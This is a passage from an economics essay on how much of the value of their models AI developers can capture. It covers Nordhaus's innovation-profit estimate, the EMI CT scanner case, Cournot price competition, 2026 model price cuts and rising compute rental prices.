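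The business cycle could also inflate the simpler estimates, since a boom raises both margins and productivity. But the versions that used ten-year averages, which smooth out most booms, gave higher values of α than the annual ones. The estimates could instead be too low if firms earn steady profits from old innovations whether or not productivity is growing, because the calculation puts much of that profit into γ₀ and does not credit it to innovation. Foreign inventions add another distortion, because they raise American productivity while their profits go abroad.

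In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus added estimates for major industries and reached the same conclusion. Independent re-estimates are hard to find, so the figure still depends largely on one economist's method.

### What the 2.2% leaves out

Society pays a good deal more than $2.20 for every $100 of benefit from innovation, because the study's 2.2% excludes the cost of making the product, the cost of the research and a normal return to investors. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004), a blog post about the study, mistakenly concluded that society pays $2.20.

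In the tax-return example, suppose that $13 of the developer's $20 price is just enough to pay for the research behind the model and give investors a normal return.

| Part of the $100 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compute to serve the customer | $5 |
| Research, including a normal return to investors | $13 |
| Profit above a normal return | $2 |
| Kept by the tax firm and its customers | $80 |

The capture share is 20%, but the profit share in Nordhaus's sense is 2%. (He would divide by the $95 cost saving, which makes it 2.1%.) If the developer charged $60 and needed $53 to cover research, the capture share would be 60% and the profit share would still be 2%. The self-financing loop depends on the capture share, because the developer buys research compute with the revenue that covers research.

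The 2.2% is also an average over all productivity growth, including growth from ideas that nobody owns. Nordhaus's example was better weather forecasts, which make many businesses more efficient without earning the forecasters a profit. If half of productivity growth came from such ideas, innovators would have captured 4.4% of the value of the other half.

The average also covers an innovation's whole life, while a developer has to pay for compute in particular years. Under Nordhaus's assumptions, a third of an innovation's discounted profits arrive in about the first 18 months. Such early income could finance a burst of growth even if the lifetime share were tiny.

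### EMI and the drug makers

EMI, a British company best known for its records, invented the CT scanner, which uses X-rays and a computer to image slices of the body. For a few years EMI did very well. Mitchell (1991), in *Playing leap-frog with Elephants*, found that medical electronics contributed almost 20% of EMI's pre-tax income in 1976, four years after the first scanner went into a London hospital. EMI eventually delivered about 1,000 scanners, according to *How CT happened*, a history by people who worked in the field. At the prices Mitchell gives, $300,000 to $600,000 each, that was $300–600 million of sales. By 1977 the company was putting about $10 million a year into medical research.

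EMI still lost the market. Most competitors ignored its patents and hoped that courts would reject them or that EMI would settle. Scanners went through four generations in about five years, and a different competitor introduced each of the last three. General Electric, which had sold X-ray machines to hospitals for decades, already had the sales and service network that EMI was trying to build. Regulators in the United States, which accounted for about two-thirds of world scanner sales, then began to restrict hospitals' purchases of expensive equipment. In 1979, EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and EMI merged with another company. It left the scanner business in 1980, though its patents later earned tens of millions of pounds in licence fees.

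Garicano and Saa-Requejo use EMI as a warning to AI developers. They say it needed rescuing because it reinvested all its scanner revenue in staying ahead. The detailed histories suggest this was only part of the problem. Mitchell describes British and American research teams that competed for money and disagreed about which design to pursue. Prospect's *Scanner in the works* adds that EMI's managers were distracted by acquisitions, including Blackpool Tower and a restaurant chain. A better-run company might have reinvested just as much and survived. But EMI still shows that a large early income can disappear within a few years when rivals can copy the product and already have the customers.

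Drug makers are near the high end. Nordhaus wrote that they seem to capture a substantial fraction of a new product's value while the patent lasts, and sometimes afterwards. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of synthetic insulin, where Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate more than two decades after their formulation patents expired because of their brands and distribution.

Drug companies have relied on more than patents to protect their profits. Merck patented the antibiotic streptomycin in 1948, but Teece notes that rivals could sometimes get around a drug patent by changing a single molecule. Drug companies responded by building sales forces that called on doctors directly. They may capture a smaller share of the value of their drugs than their profits suggest. Someone who would die without insulin would pay almost anything for it, so even a very high price could be a small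 part of its value to them.

### Using the average to forecast AI

Nordhaus applied his estimate to the technology shares of the late 1990s. He calculated that if computer and internet firms could keep half or more of the value they created, their shares should have risen in value by $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they could keep only 7%, the rise should have been $410 billion. He concluded that investors had greatly overestimated how much of the value these firms would keep. His conclusion was reasonable for the sector at the time, but an industry average can include a few very large winners, and Google came out of the same period as one of the most profitable companies in the world.

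The estimate also comes from an economy in which productivity grew slowly, at a little over 1% a year. Nordhaus's margin formula gives very different results for an industry that improves quickly, even with α fixed at 7%:

| Productivity growth | Decay of the innovator's advantage | Extra profit margin over cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% a year | 20% a year | 0.5% |
| 15% a year | 20% a year | 21% |
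| 15% a year | 50% a year | 3% |

An innovator that keeps only 7% of each new saving can have a large margin if new savings arrive almost as fast as old advantages fade. AI improves quickly, but rivals also catch up quickly, so either of the last two rows could be closer to the truth. If costs fall faster than the advantage decays, the formula has no stable answer.

A few per cent of the value created is a sensible first guess for the excess profits of AI developers as a group over several decades. But using 2.2% as the capture share would be a serious mistake. If Anthropic's $68 billion a year were 2.2% of the value its models created, users would have been willing to pay about $3.1 trillion a year for them, roughly a tenth of US economic output. That is hard to believe of one company's models in 2026, so Anthropic's capture share is probably well above 2.2%, even if its shareholders never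 earn more than a normal return.

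## How price competition limits what model developers can charge

A developer can rarely charge the full value of its model's work, because customers can use another model instead. Suppose a frontier model, one of the most capable on sale, does a job worth $100 to a customer. An open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters so that anyone with compute can run it, does the job less well. Its work is worth $80 and costs the customer $5, leaving them $75 better off. The customer will choose the frontier model only if it leaves them at least as well off, so its developer can charge at most $25.

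Highest price = (value of the frontier model's work − value of the alternative's work) + price of the alternative

A small difference in ability can create a $20 difference in value. If each mistake costs the customer $500, a model that gets 1% of jobs wrong is worth $20 more per job than one that gets 5% wrong.

| Value of the frontier model's work | Value of the alternative's work | Price of the alternative | Highest frontier price | Highest capture share |
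|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $60 | $5 | $45 | 45% |
| $100 | $80 | $5 | $25 | 25% |
| $100 | $95 | $5 | $10 | 10% |
| $100 | $100 | $5 | $5 | 5% |
| $200 | $160 | $5 | $45 | 23% |
| $200 | $180 | $5 | $25 | 13% |

In the last two rows, AI has improved enough to do work worth $200. If the alternative improves in proportion, the gap doubles to $40 and the developer can capture almost as large a share as before. If the gap stays at $20, the price stays at $25 and customers keep all the added value. A developer can therefore stay ahead of its rivals by the same amount every year and still capture a shrinking share of the value.

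### From two identical products to a few different ones

The price may be well below this ceiling, depending on how developers compete. Suppose two developers sell identical models, each spends $5 to serve a job, and each has enough compute to serve the whole market. If one charges $20, the other can take all its customers by charging $19. They keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $5. Even with only two developers, the margin is then zero, and neither can recover what it spent on training.

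Undercutting makes less sense for a firm that has little spare capacity. The Cournot model assumes that firms choose how much to supply and that the price then settles at the level where customers buy all of it. This fits developers reasonably well, because they have to order compute a year or two ahead.

Suppose demand is a straight line, P = a − b × Q, where P is the price, Q is the number of jobs sold, a is the value of the most valuable job, and b is how much the price has to fall to sell one more. Serving a job costs s. A firm that supplies q jobs earns P − s on an extra job, but the extra job lowers the price of all its other jobs by b. It stops expanding when P − s = b × q. With n identical firms, Q = n × q, and solving the two equations gives:

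P = s + (a − s) ÷ (n + 1)

Industry profit = n × (a − s)² ÷ (b × (n + 1)²)

The largest surplus that developers and customers could share is (a − s)² ÷ 2b, which they would reach if AI did every job worth more than it costs to serve. Dividing profit by this amount gives:

Developers' share of the possible surplus = 2n ÷ (n + 1)²

This is a profit share, measured before research and training costs. The table also shows the capture share and the growth factor from the self-financing loop. It assumes that the most valuable job is worth $100 and that serving a job costs $5. As in the earlier example, it also assumes that 40% of compute serves customers and that developers have no other costs.

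| Number of firms | Price | Developers' share of the possible surplus | Customers' share | Capture share | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $52.50 | 50% | 25% | 69% | 4.2 |
| 3 | $28.75 | 37.5% | 56% | 45% | 2.3 |
| 4 | $24.00 | 32% | 64% | 39% | 1.9 |
| 10 | $13.64 | 17% | 83% | 24% | 1.1 |
| Price equal to cost | $5.00 | 0% | 100% | 10% | 0.4 |

(The two surplus shares do not always add up to 100%, because a price above cost puts off some customers and that surplus is lost.)

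Even with ten firms, the price is nearly three times the cost of serving a job, and the reinvestment loop barely continues. But ten firms divide a smaller total profit among more research programmes, so each firm gets under 2% of the possible surplus, compared with 12.5% when there are three.

Differences between products can protect margins even when firms compete on price. Suppose two models do equally good work on average, but customers' preferences are spread evenly, from those who would pay $10 more for one to those who would pay $10 more for the other. If serving a job costs $5, both developers will charge $15. If one then cut its price by $1, it would win 5% of all customers from its rival, earning about $10 in margin on each, but it would also lose $1 on each of the 50% it already has, so the gain and loss would cancel out.

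Switching costs raise the ceiling on what developers can charge. If moving to another model costs a firm $10,000 in engineering and testing, and the firm expects to run 1,000 jobs before it reconsiders, staying saves it $10 a job, so the ceiling rises from $25 to $35. Developers may have to give up some of this gain in advance through discounts to win customers whom they can charge more later.

### The dispute over developers' margins

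Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the AI industry is close to the case of identical products. Older software companies often relied on network effects, where a service becomes more useful as more people join it. A person whose friends are all on Facebook cannot easily leave. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out that a business that sends text to a language model and gets text back has no such tie and can change developers by editing a setting. If the leading developers all raised their prices, customers could move to less capable models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that MiniMax M2.5, a popular Chinese open-weight model, cost $1.15 per million output tokens when Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25.

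That comparison also shows that a developer can charge far more than the cheapest alternative. Anthropic charged almost 22 times as much as MiniMax and still had plenty of customers. If the two models used similar numbers of tokens, those customers thought the better output was worth at least $23.85 more per million tokens.

Amodei expects positive margins to last. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he compared AI to cloud computing, where high entry costs leave three or four large firms. A newcomer would need perhaps $100 billion and a lot of skill, and its entry would reduce the profits that made the market attractive. He cited the Cournot model to explain why competition among a few firms doesn't drive margins to zero. He also thinks AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, even within a single field such as coding.

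Dwarkesh Patel objected that a developer's margin depends on how good the alternative is, so developers can make money only while they keep improving. He suggested that a developer that stopped training might earn profits for two months before losing its advantage.

The gap in value between a leading developer's model and a follower's is roughly the speed of progress multiplied by the follower's delay. If progress adds $40 a year to the value of a job and the follower is six months behind, the gap is $20. If progress stops, the follower catches up within six months and the gap disappears. After that, developers can keep a margin only if their models differ in other ways, if customers can't easily switch, or if few firms can supply a model that good.

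Amodei's argument is weakest on the number of suppliers. The entry costs he describes apply to training a frontier model, but once someone publishes an equally good open-weight model, any firm with enough compute can sell its output. In the Cournot example, three firms charge $28.75. If an open-weight model offered $80 of work for $5 even to the customer who values the firms' models most, at $100, that customer would gain $75 by using it. The customer would then pay the three firms at most $25, so they could not keep charging $28.75.

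The economics of training favour a small number of developers. A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has compute for, so a large developer spreads the cost over more jobs. It can also afford to train a better model, which does more with each chip. Epoch AI estimates that a tenfold increase in training compute can replace roughly a tenfold increase in inference compute, though the estimate is very uncertain and applies only over a limited range. Within that range, a developer with twice as much compute for both training and inference could produce four times the output. But if a developer publishes a model's parameters, other firms can benefit from the training without paying for it.

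### How easily customers switch

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best public evidence on customers' choices. It covers Microsoft's Azure cloud service and OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. On OpenRouter, the leading developer changed often. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50% in early 2025, Google's passed 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI's grew rapidly after it released a cheap coding model in August. None of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February.

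Usage in the days around each model launch suggests that customers switch between developers less easily than they appear to. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Most customers who moved were already using an Anthropic model. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, seems to have attracted new work rather than taking it from rivals.

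In any given month of the Azure data, just over half of firms used a single model, and most of the others sent more than 90% of their work to one. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that firms try new models but rarely divide their work among several.

Both datasets have limits. OpenRouter attracts start-ups and programmers who want to switch easily, and it handles just under 1% of the market for running language models, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Azure's customers are more typical businesses, but during the study they had few leading models to choose from besides OpenAI's.

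One reason firms stay with a developer is that their employees learn how its model behaves, where it fails and how to word instructions for it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, include this learning in a theoretical model of an established developer, a later entrant and a firm that deploys AI. The more the firm uses the established developer's AI model in the first period, the less it costs to adapt that developer's next one. When this effect is very strong, the developer does best by charging a low price at first to build up use. Xu, Wang and colleagues assume this effect rather than measure it, and AI agents that can rewrite instructions and run tests may reduce it. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, already considers changing models trivial for programmers, whose coding tools often let them do it with a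 single setting.

Demirer and colleagues found large price differences among the many companies that run the same open-weight models, and estimated that a company that cut its price by 1% gained only about 1.1% more use. The simplest theory implies that the cheapest company should take nearly all the business, and differences in speed and reliability explain part of why it doesn't. The estimate describes competition between companies running the same model, and demand for AI as a whole should respond less to price. If a general price cut of 1% raises total use by less than 1%, it reduces the industry's revenue in the short run, though lower prices may bring in much more work over several years.

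### What has happened to prices

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen sharply. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell to about a thousandth of its starting level in two years. The OECD's index of quality-adjusted prices, which covers language models in general rather than only the cheapest at each level, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) put the cost per task of its Luna model at about 6% of what similar performance had cost a year earlier.

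In 2025, the average price customers paid on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, because customers kept moving to better models. Developers of closed models, whose parameters are private, rarely changed a model's price after launch. They usually sold each new version for about the same price as the old one, so competition gave customers better models rather than lower prices.

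In 2026, developers began to cut their prices directly. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% three weeks after the model's launch, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) named cheap Chinese open-weight models as one source of pressure. Woolf noted that at its old price, Luna would have compared badly with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. Three weeks after cutting Luna's price, OpenAI also cut the price of its most powerful model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In September it launched GPT-6 Sol at half of GPT-5.6 Sol's reduced price.

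Prices for the most expensive models took a little longer to fall. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 in June at less than half the price of the earlier Mythos Preview, and OpenAI initially matched Fable 5's price.

| 2026 | Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 |
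| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |

OpenAI and Anthropic both undercut their own best models in September. Woolf found GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price, and thought the cheaper Opus 5.5 was better than Fable 5.1. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at 20% below Astra's price, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) described an industry price war. OpenAI matched the new price eight days later with its next Astra model, according to the price tracker *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

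List prices leave out some discounts. Fable 5.1 had the same basic price as Fable 5, but Anthropic charged 75% less for text the model had already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Coding agents reread the whole conversation at every step, so this text makes up most of what they process. Woolf estimates that the change cut the cost of using the model by 70% to 75%, on the basis that reused text accounts for 96% to 99% of spending. If reused text instead made up 97% of tokens, with 2% new input and 1% output, the bill would fall by about 44%.

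Customers' payments confirm that 2026 was different. Woolf cites data from Vercel, which routes requests to many developers' models, showing that the average cost per token had fallen to 43% of its April level by October. Total spending still rose. The cost per job may have fallen less, because agents use many more tokens than chatbots.

A price cut reduces a developer's margin only if its costs fall by less. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needed less compute to run than Opus 5 and that its price reflected this. OpenAI cut its serving costs by 20% and also reported raising the efficiency of producing tokens by more than 15%. If the two savings combine, costs fell by about 30%, far less than the 80% cut to Luna's price.

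### How close the alternatives are

Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Most customers still chose closed models. The open-weight share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Customers who paid more for closed models may have found differences that benchmarks miss, or they may have cared about privacy, support or a familiar brand.

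Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models can set the price even with a small market share, because closed developers have to charge little enough to keep their customers from leaving. Business customers quoted in The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* credited both open models and cheaper closed ones with holding down their costs.

Someone has to keep paying to train open-weight models, and some companies can do so without earning the money back from the models. In October 2026 Meta released a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the parameters of another model, Muse Spark Open. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from either. Garicano and Saa-Requejo want a coalition of middle-sized countries to pay for a shared open model, one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the market competitive.

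People disagree about how far behind the open models are. In a comment under Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay, a co-author of one of the proposals they cite pointed to a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and argued that Chinese open models were falling further behind. Even if this is right, the wider gap would only partly protect the leading developers from price competition, because they also compete with each other. The September and November price cuts look more like a response to a close rival at the frontier than to a distant open model.

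The ceiling also varies with the type of work. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, reported that mid-tier models offered 90% of the capability of the best ones at a sixth of the cost. If 90% of the capability gave 90% of the value, the price of the best model could not exceed the mid-tier price plus 10% of the value. That limit is 12% of the value, which is below the break-even share of 15.6% in the earlier example. The assumption may be close to correct for translation, but in difficult software the missing 10% of capability may decide whether the program works at all, and the ceiling would then be far higher.

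Usage on OpenRouter fits this pattern. On average, programmers chose much more capable models than people who wanted translations, and 90% of all tokens came from models clearly below the best available.

Counts of competitors are mixed evidence for Amodei's claim that only a few firms will survive. As more developers entered the market, the OECD's count of active language models rose from 22 to 453 between January 2024 and April 2026. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from 2 to 8, and they typically held such a position for only a few months. But most of the newcomers that Demirer and colleagues counted publish their models' weights. The number of developers with closed models stayed at 10 from April to December 2025. The number of companies running models for customers, mostly open-weight ones, rose from 48 to 90 over the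 same period, so it is evidently much easier to sell the output of an existing model than to train a leading one.

For many types of work, including programming, OpenRouter was about as concentrated as a market with two or three equal firms. In the Cournot model, that would give developers around 40% of the possible surplus. Translation was more concentrated, but its users paid only $0.17 per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation. A developer can dominate a type of work and still have to charge very little if a cheap alternative does it almost as well.

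### Competing on research instead of price

Developers can compete away their profits by spending more on research or by cutting prices. Accounting profit might be zero in both cases, but the effect on compute is very different. The table uses the tax-return example, where a price war cut the charge from $20 to $6, and assumes the developer had $12.50 of compute in total for each job last year.

| For each job | Rivalry in research | Rivalry in prices |
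|---|---|---|
| Price | $20 | $6 |
| Compute to serve the customer | $5 | $5 |
| Left for research compute | $15 | $1 |
| Profit after research | $0 | $0 |
| Kept by the customer | $80 | $94 |
| Growth factor | 1.6 | 0.48 |

If developers compete on research, the developer spends all its revenue on compute and can afford 60% more than last year. But if they compete on price, the customer keeps the other $14, and the developer can afford less than half of last year's compute. We can therefore infer little about the speed of the loop from low reported profits unless we know which kind of competition caused them.

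Amodei expects developers to compete on both price and research, but he puts more weight on research. In his account, a few developers push each other to spend more on research, and high gross margins fund that spending. This would help compute grow, though some of the money would pay for duplicate experiments. If three developers each spend $10 billion testing similar ideas, they buy $30 billion of compute but learn less than one developer could with the full $30 billion.

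Competition to improve models can also keep prices down. Suppose a leader and a follower both improve their models, so that a job done by the leader's model rises in value from $100 to $150 and one done by the follower's rises from $80 to $130. The gap is still $20, so if the follower keeps charging $5, the leader cannot charge more than $25. Both developers had to keep spending to avoid falling behind, but customers receive the whole $50 improvement. The leader earns more only if better models bring in more jobs, as they did in 2026.

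### If AI does the research

AI that can do AI research would speed up progress, but this raises a developer's ceiling only if the time its rivals take to catch up does not shrink in proportion. In the earlier example, progress added $40 a year to the value of a job and the follower was six months behind, so the gap was $20. If automated research doubles the speed of progress and the delay stays at six months, the gap grows to $40 and the ceiling rises from $25 to $45. If the delay shrinks to three months, the ceiling stays at $25. If it shrinks to one month, the gap falls to less than $7 and the ceiling to less than $12.

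There are good reasons to expect the delay to persist. A developer can use its best model internally before selling it, or refuse to sell it at all. Testing the ideas that AI researchers come up with also takes compute, which favours developers that already have a lot of it. The OECD lists self-improving models and selective access to the best models among the things that could make a lead last. Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that self-improvement could be an exception to their argument. They compare it to Google's search engine, which improved with use and so attracted more use. They doubt that this will happen where customers keep control of the data that would improve the model.

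Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, leans toward the view that AI developers will lose their advantage. AI research depends heavily on raw intellectual ability, which capable AI would make abundant, and he thinks few technologies spread as quickly as new methods for building AI. Amodei accepted that if AI models could build other models, that ability might spread throughout the economy. But he thought companies in almost every other industry would then lose their advantage too, and that this would come well after AI systems became as capable as Nobel Prize winners.

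The two arguments concern different research inputs. Ideas spread easily through publications, departing employees and the study of rivals' models, but compute does not. Followers should catch up quickly if automated research is limited mainly by ideas. If it is limited mainly by compute for experiments, the leader can spend its revenue on a larger research programme, which may help it stay ahead.

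So far, AI has sped up parts of research without giving any developer a secure lead. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten some of the software that runs OpenAI's models, and had designed and run hundreds of experiments to make them more efficient. The next day, OpenAI announced that it was passing the savings on to customers by cutting the prices of Luna and Terra. A developer whose rivals were years behind could have kept the savings and spent them on compute.

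## What chip makers and owners of compute take

Developers compete with each other for compute as well as for customers. When chips and data centres are scarce, developers bid up the price, and part of the margin they earn from customers passes to the owners. Economists call this income a scarcity rent, which is what the owner of an input earns beyond its cost and a normal return on the investment because nobody can quickly supply more of it.

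### How bidding turns margin into rent

Suppose data centre owners have 10 gigawatts to rent and cannot build more this year. Each megawatt costs them $12.5 million a year, including a normal return. One developer has enough demand to fill 4 gigawatts and earns $50 million from each megawatt that serves its customers. A second developer could also fill 4 gigawatts and earns $40 million per megawatt. Smaller companies that run open-weight models earn $15 million per megawatt and would rent whatever is left. The price settles at $15 million, far less than either developer could afford, because above that the smaller companies would leave and 2 gigawatts would stand empty.

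Then demand for AI grows, and each developer could use 6 gigawatts. Together they want more compute than exists, so they outbid the smaller companies and then bid against each other. The price rises to $40 million per megawatt, where the second developer stops bidding. The owners' rent rises from $2.5 million to $27.5 million per megawatt. The better developer keeps $10 million per megawatt, which is how much more it can earn than its rival, and the rival keeps nothing.

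On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel found it strange that Anthropic could earn at least four times what its compute cost, and asked whether the price of compute wouldn't eventually rise to match. Dylan Patel thinks it has begun to. He said that at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, anyone can download an open-weight model, rent some chips and make money, so developers that want a much larger share of the supply will have to outbid all of these users.

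Scarcity raises c, the yearly cost of a megawatt in the growth formula. The table holds revenue at $50 million per megawatt serving customers, the share of compute serving them at 40%, and v at $200 million, and it assumes no other costs.

| Price of a megawatt | Research compute that the profit from one megawatt of serving can rent | Break-even capture share | Growth factor if all compute costs this much | Growth factor if old leases stay at $12.5 million |
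|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12.5 million | 3 megawatts | 16% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| $25 million | 1 megawatt | 31% | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| $40 million | 0.25 megawatts | 50% | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Even at $40 million a megawatt, the developer earns $10 million more than it pays for each extra megawatt it rents to serve customers. But it uses 1.5 megawatts for research for every megawatt of serving, and the profit now covers only a sixth of the cost of that research compute.

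The last column shows how much long leases help. From 1,000 megawatts the developer earns $20 billion and pays $12.5 billion in rent. With the remaining $7.5 billion it can rent another 300 megawatts at $25 million each. If other running costs took 30% of revenue, it could add only 60 megawatts. Its compute keeps growing until the old leases expire. All of its compute then costs $25 million per megawatt, and the amount it can rent shrinks.

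### Rental prices in 2026

GPU rents rose for most of the year. In April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase for the H100, a chip from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, and attributed it to the popularity of Anthropic's coding tool, the spread of open-weight models and a wave of newly funded AI companies. gmays' *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%* reported that rents for the newer Blackwell chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months.

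Renting a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, cost $8.92 an hour by early December on the index of the data company Ornn, up from $6.38 three months earlier. SemiAnalysis's index showed a rise from $5.52 to $6.62 over the same period (both sets of figures are from Syzov, 2026, *The AI bubble is holding firm*). The two indexes' price levels differ so much that only the direction of the change is reliable.

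One of SpaceX's contracts can be used to convert these hourly rents into prices per megawatt. The Next Web reported in June that Google would pay SpaceX, which owns large data centres in and around Memphis, $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, starting in October. That is roughly $11.50 per chip per hour. Dylan Patel puts the same deal at $40 million per megawatt a year, so each dollar of hourly rent corresponds to about $3.5 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, B200s rented for between $23 million and $31 million per megawatt a year in December. The conversion is rough because chips differ in how much power they draw, but both figures are well above the $12.5 million in the example.

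Old chips normally lose value as better ones appear, so their prices are a good test of scarcity. Nvidia told investors in November that customers were renewing multi-year Hopper contracts at twice the original price, according to an automated summary, DoNews' *Nvidia GPU rental prices rise across the board* (2026). Nvidia has an interest in reporting this, and posted prices for chips of Hopper's age rose less. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks 75 providers, shows that the median hourly price of chips released from 2020 to 2023, including Hopper, rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. Over the same period, the median rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for chips released since 2024 and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest group. These medians also reflect changes in which chips were on offer.

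Prices then weakened in November. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, close to what Anthropic and Google already paid. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 Hopper chips, and SpaceX offered them to others at $5 an hour when the market rate was $6.53. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported that AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out their own surplus capacity.

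Part of the November fall probably came from a new US rule that stops Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres. According to Syzov, the head of one cloud company told TechCrunch that the rule would return perhaps 1 gigawatt to the market. That is about 3% of what Dylan Patel expects the world to add in 2026. Ornn's head of markets called the fall a one-time dip. New supply could matter more, because JPMorgan, as cited by Parekh, estimates that shipments of AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

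While rents rose, the price of AI output fell. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) concludes that the industry's costs exceed what it can charge, and that the gap is growing. The two price trends don't establish that, because more efficient models and chips can offset lower token prices. But rising rents would still reduce the developer's margin, and Anthropic gave expensive short-term compute as the main reason for its third-quarter operating loss. Phillips also reports that the businesses that use AI most are slowing their spending fastest, so more volume may not make up for lower prices.

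### How the supply chain divides the rent

SpaceX could charge high prices because it had built its data centres before it had customers for them. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October, the two companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month starting in December, and up to $120.5 billion in total by 2029, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ's *Anthropic becomes SpaceX's largest single customer* (2026). Anthropic's total revenue averaged $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter.

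Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue that quarter, more than the US government. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported that SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion, although this includes sales of its own AI products and revenue from a company it acquired. In September SpaceX signed another, unnamed customer for $1.11 billion a month, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026).

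Dylan Patel said that at these prices SpaceX would recover its whole investment in a year. That is about right for Google's $40 million per megawatt a year, since he and his colleagues put the capital cost of Nvidia's systems at about $38 million per megawatt. At the $25 million he gives for Anthropic, it would take a year and a half. Both estimates leave out buildings and electricity. Chips last for several years, so much of the later income would be profit. Not all of that profit is scarcity rent, because either side can end these contracts with 90 days' notice, and an owner that could lose its customer so quickly would want a higher price even if chips were plentiful.

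Chip makers were already taking a large share before rents rose, and the ordinary price of $12.5 million includes that share. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, a gross margin of 74.8% and net income of $65.3 billion, or about $56 of every $100 in revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia would probably earn a good margin even if chips were plentiful, because rivals find its designs and software hard to match. Scarcity adds to that margin, but Nvidia's accounts don't show how much.

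Some of Nvidia's suppliers can also raise prices. AI chips need a lot of memory, and three companies make nearly all of it. On the podcast, Dwarkesh Patel quoted an earlier estimate that a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems takes about 170,000 silicon wafers of memory, compared with 55,000 from TSMC's N3 process, one of its most advanced. According to Dylan Patel, the memory makers earned almost nothing from AI in 2023, but by 2026 they were raising prices quickly and capturing far more value than TSMC, which raises its prices slowly. In April, SemiAnalysis had already linked higher memory prices to the surge in AI demand.

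Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Higher memory prices may be one cause. The launch of a new generation of chips may be another, because early production often costs more.

### Long contracts and rationing

Most owners of compute cannot do what SpaceX did. Dylan Patel says that a typical cloud company finds a customer, signs a lease with it for several years, and borrows against that lease to build the data centre. The lease fixes the price long before the first chip runs, so the customer benefits if compute becomes scarce in the meantime. Patel therefore expects most compute to cost less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027.

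Companies that can build with their own money can wait for a better price. Patel names Meta as the other large example. Once its chips are running, Meta can compare what it would earn from using them itself to what Anthropic or OpenAI would pay.

Long contracts also delay price cuts. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, raised its prices by 20% in early 2026 and extended its minimum contract from one year to three, as gmays reported. A developer that signed then would still pay the higher price if rents fell in 2027. Anthropic could return its Hopper chips because its lease was ending.

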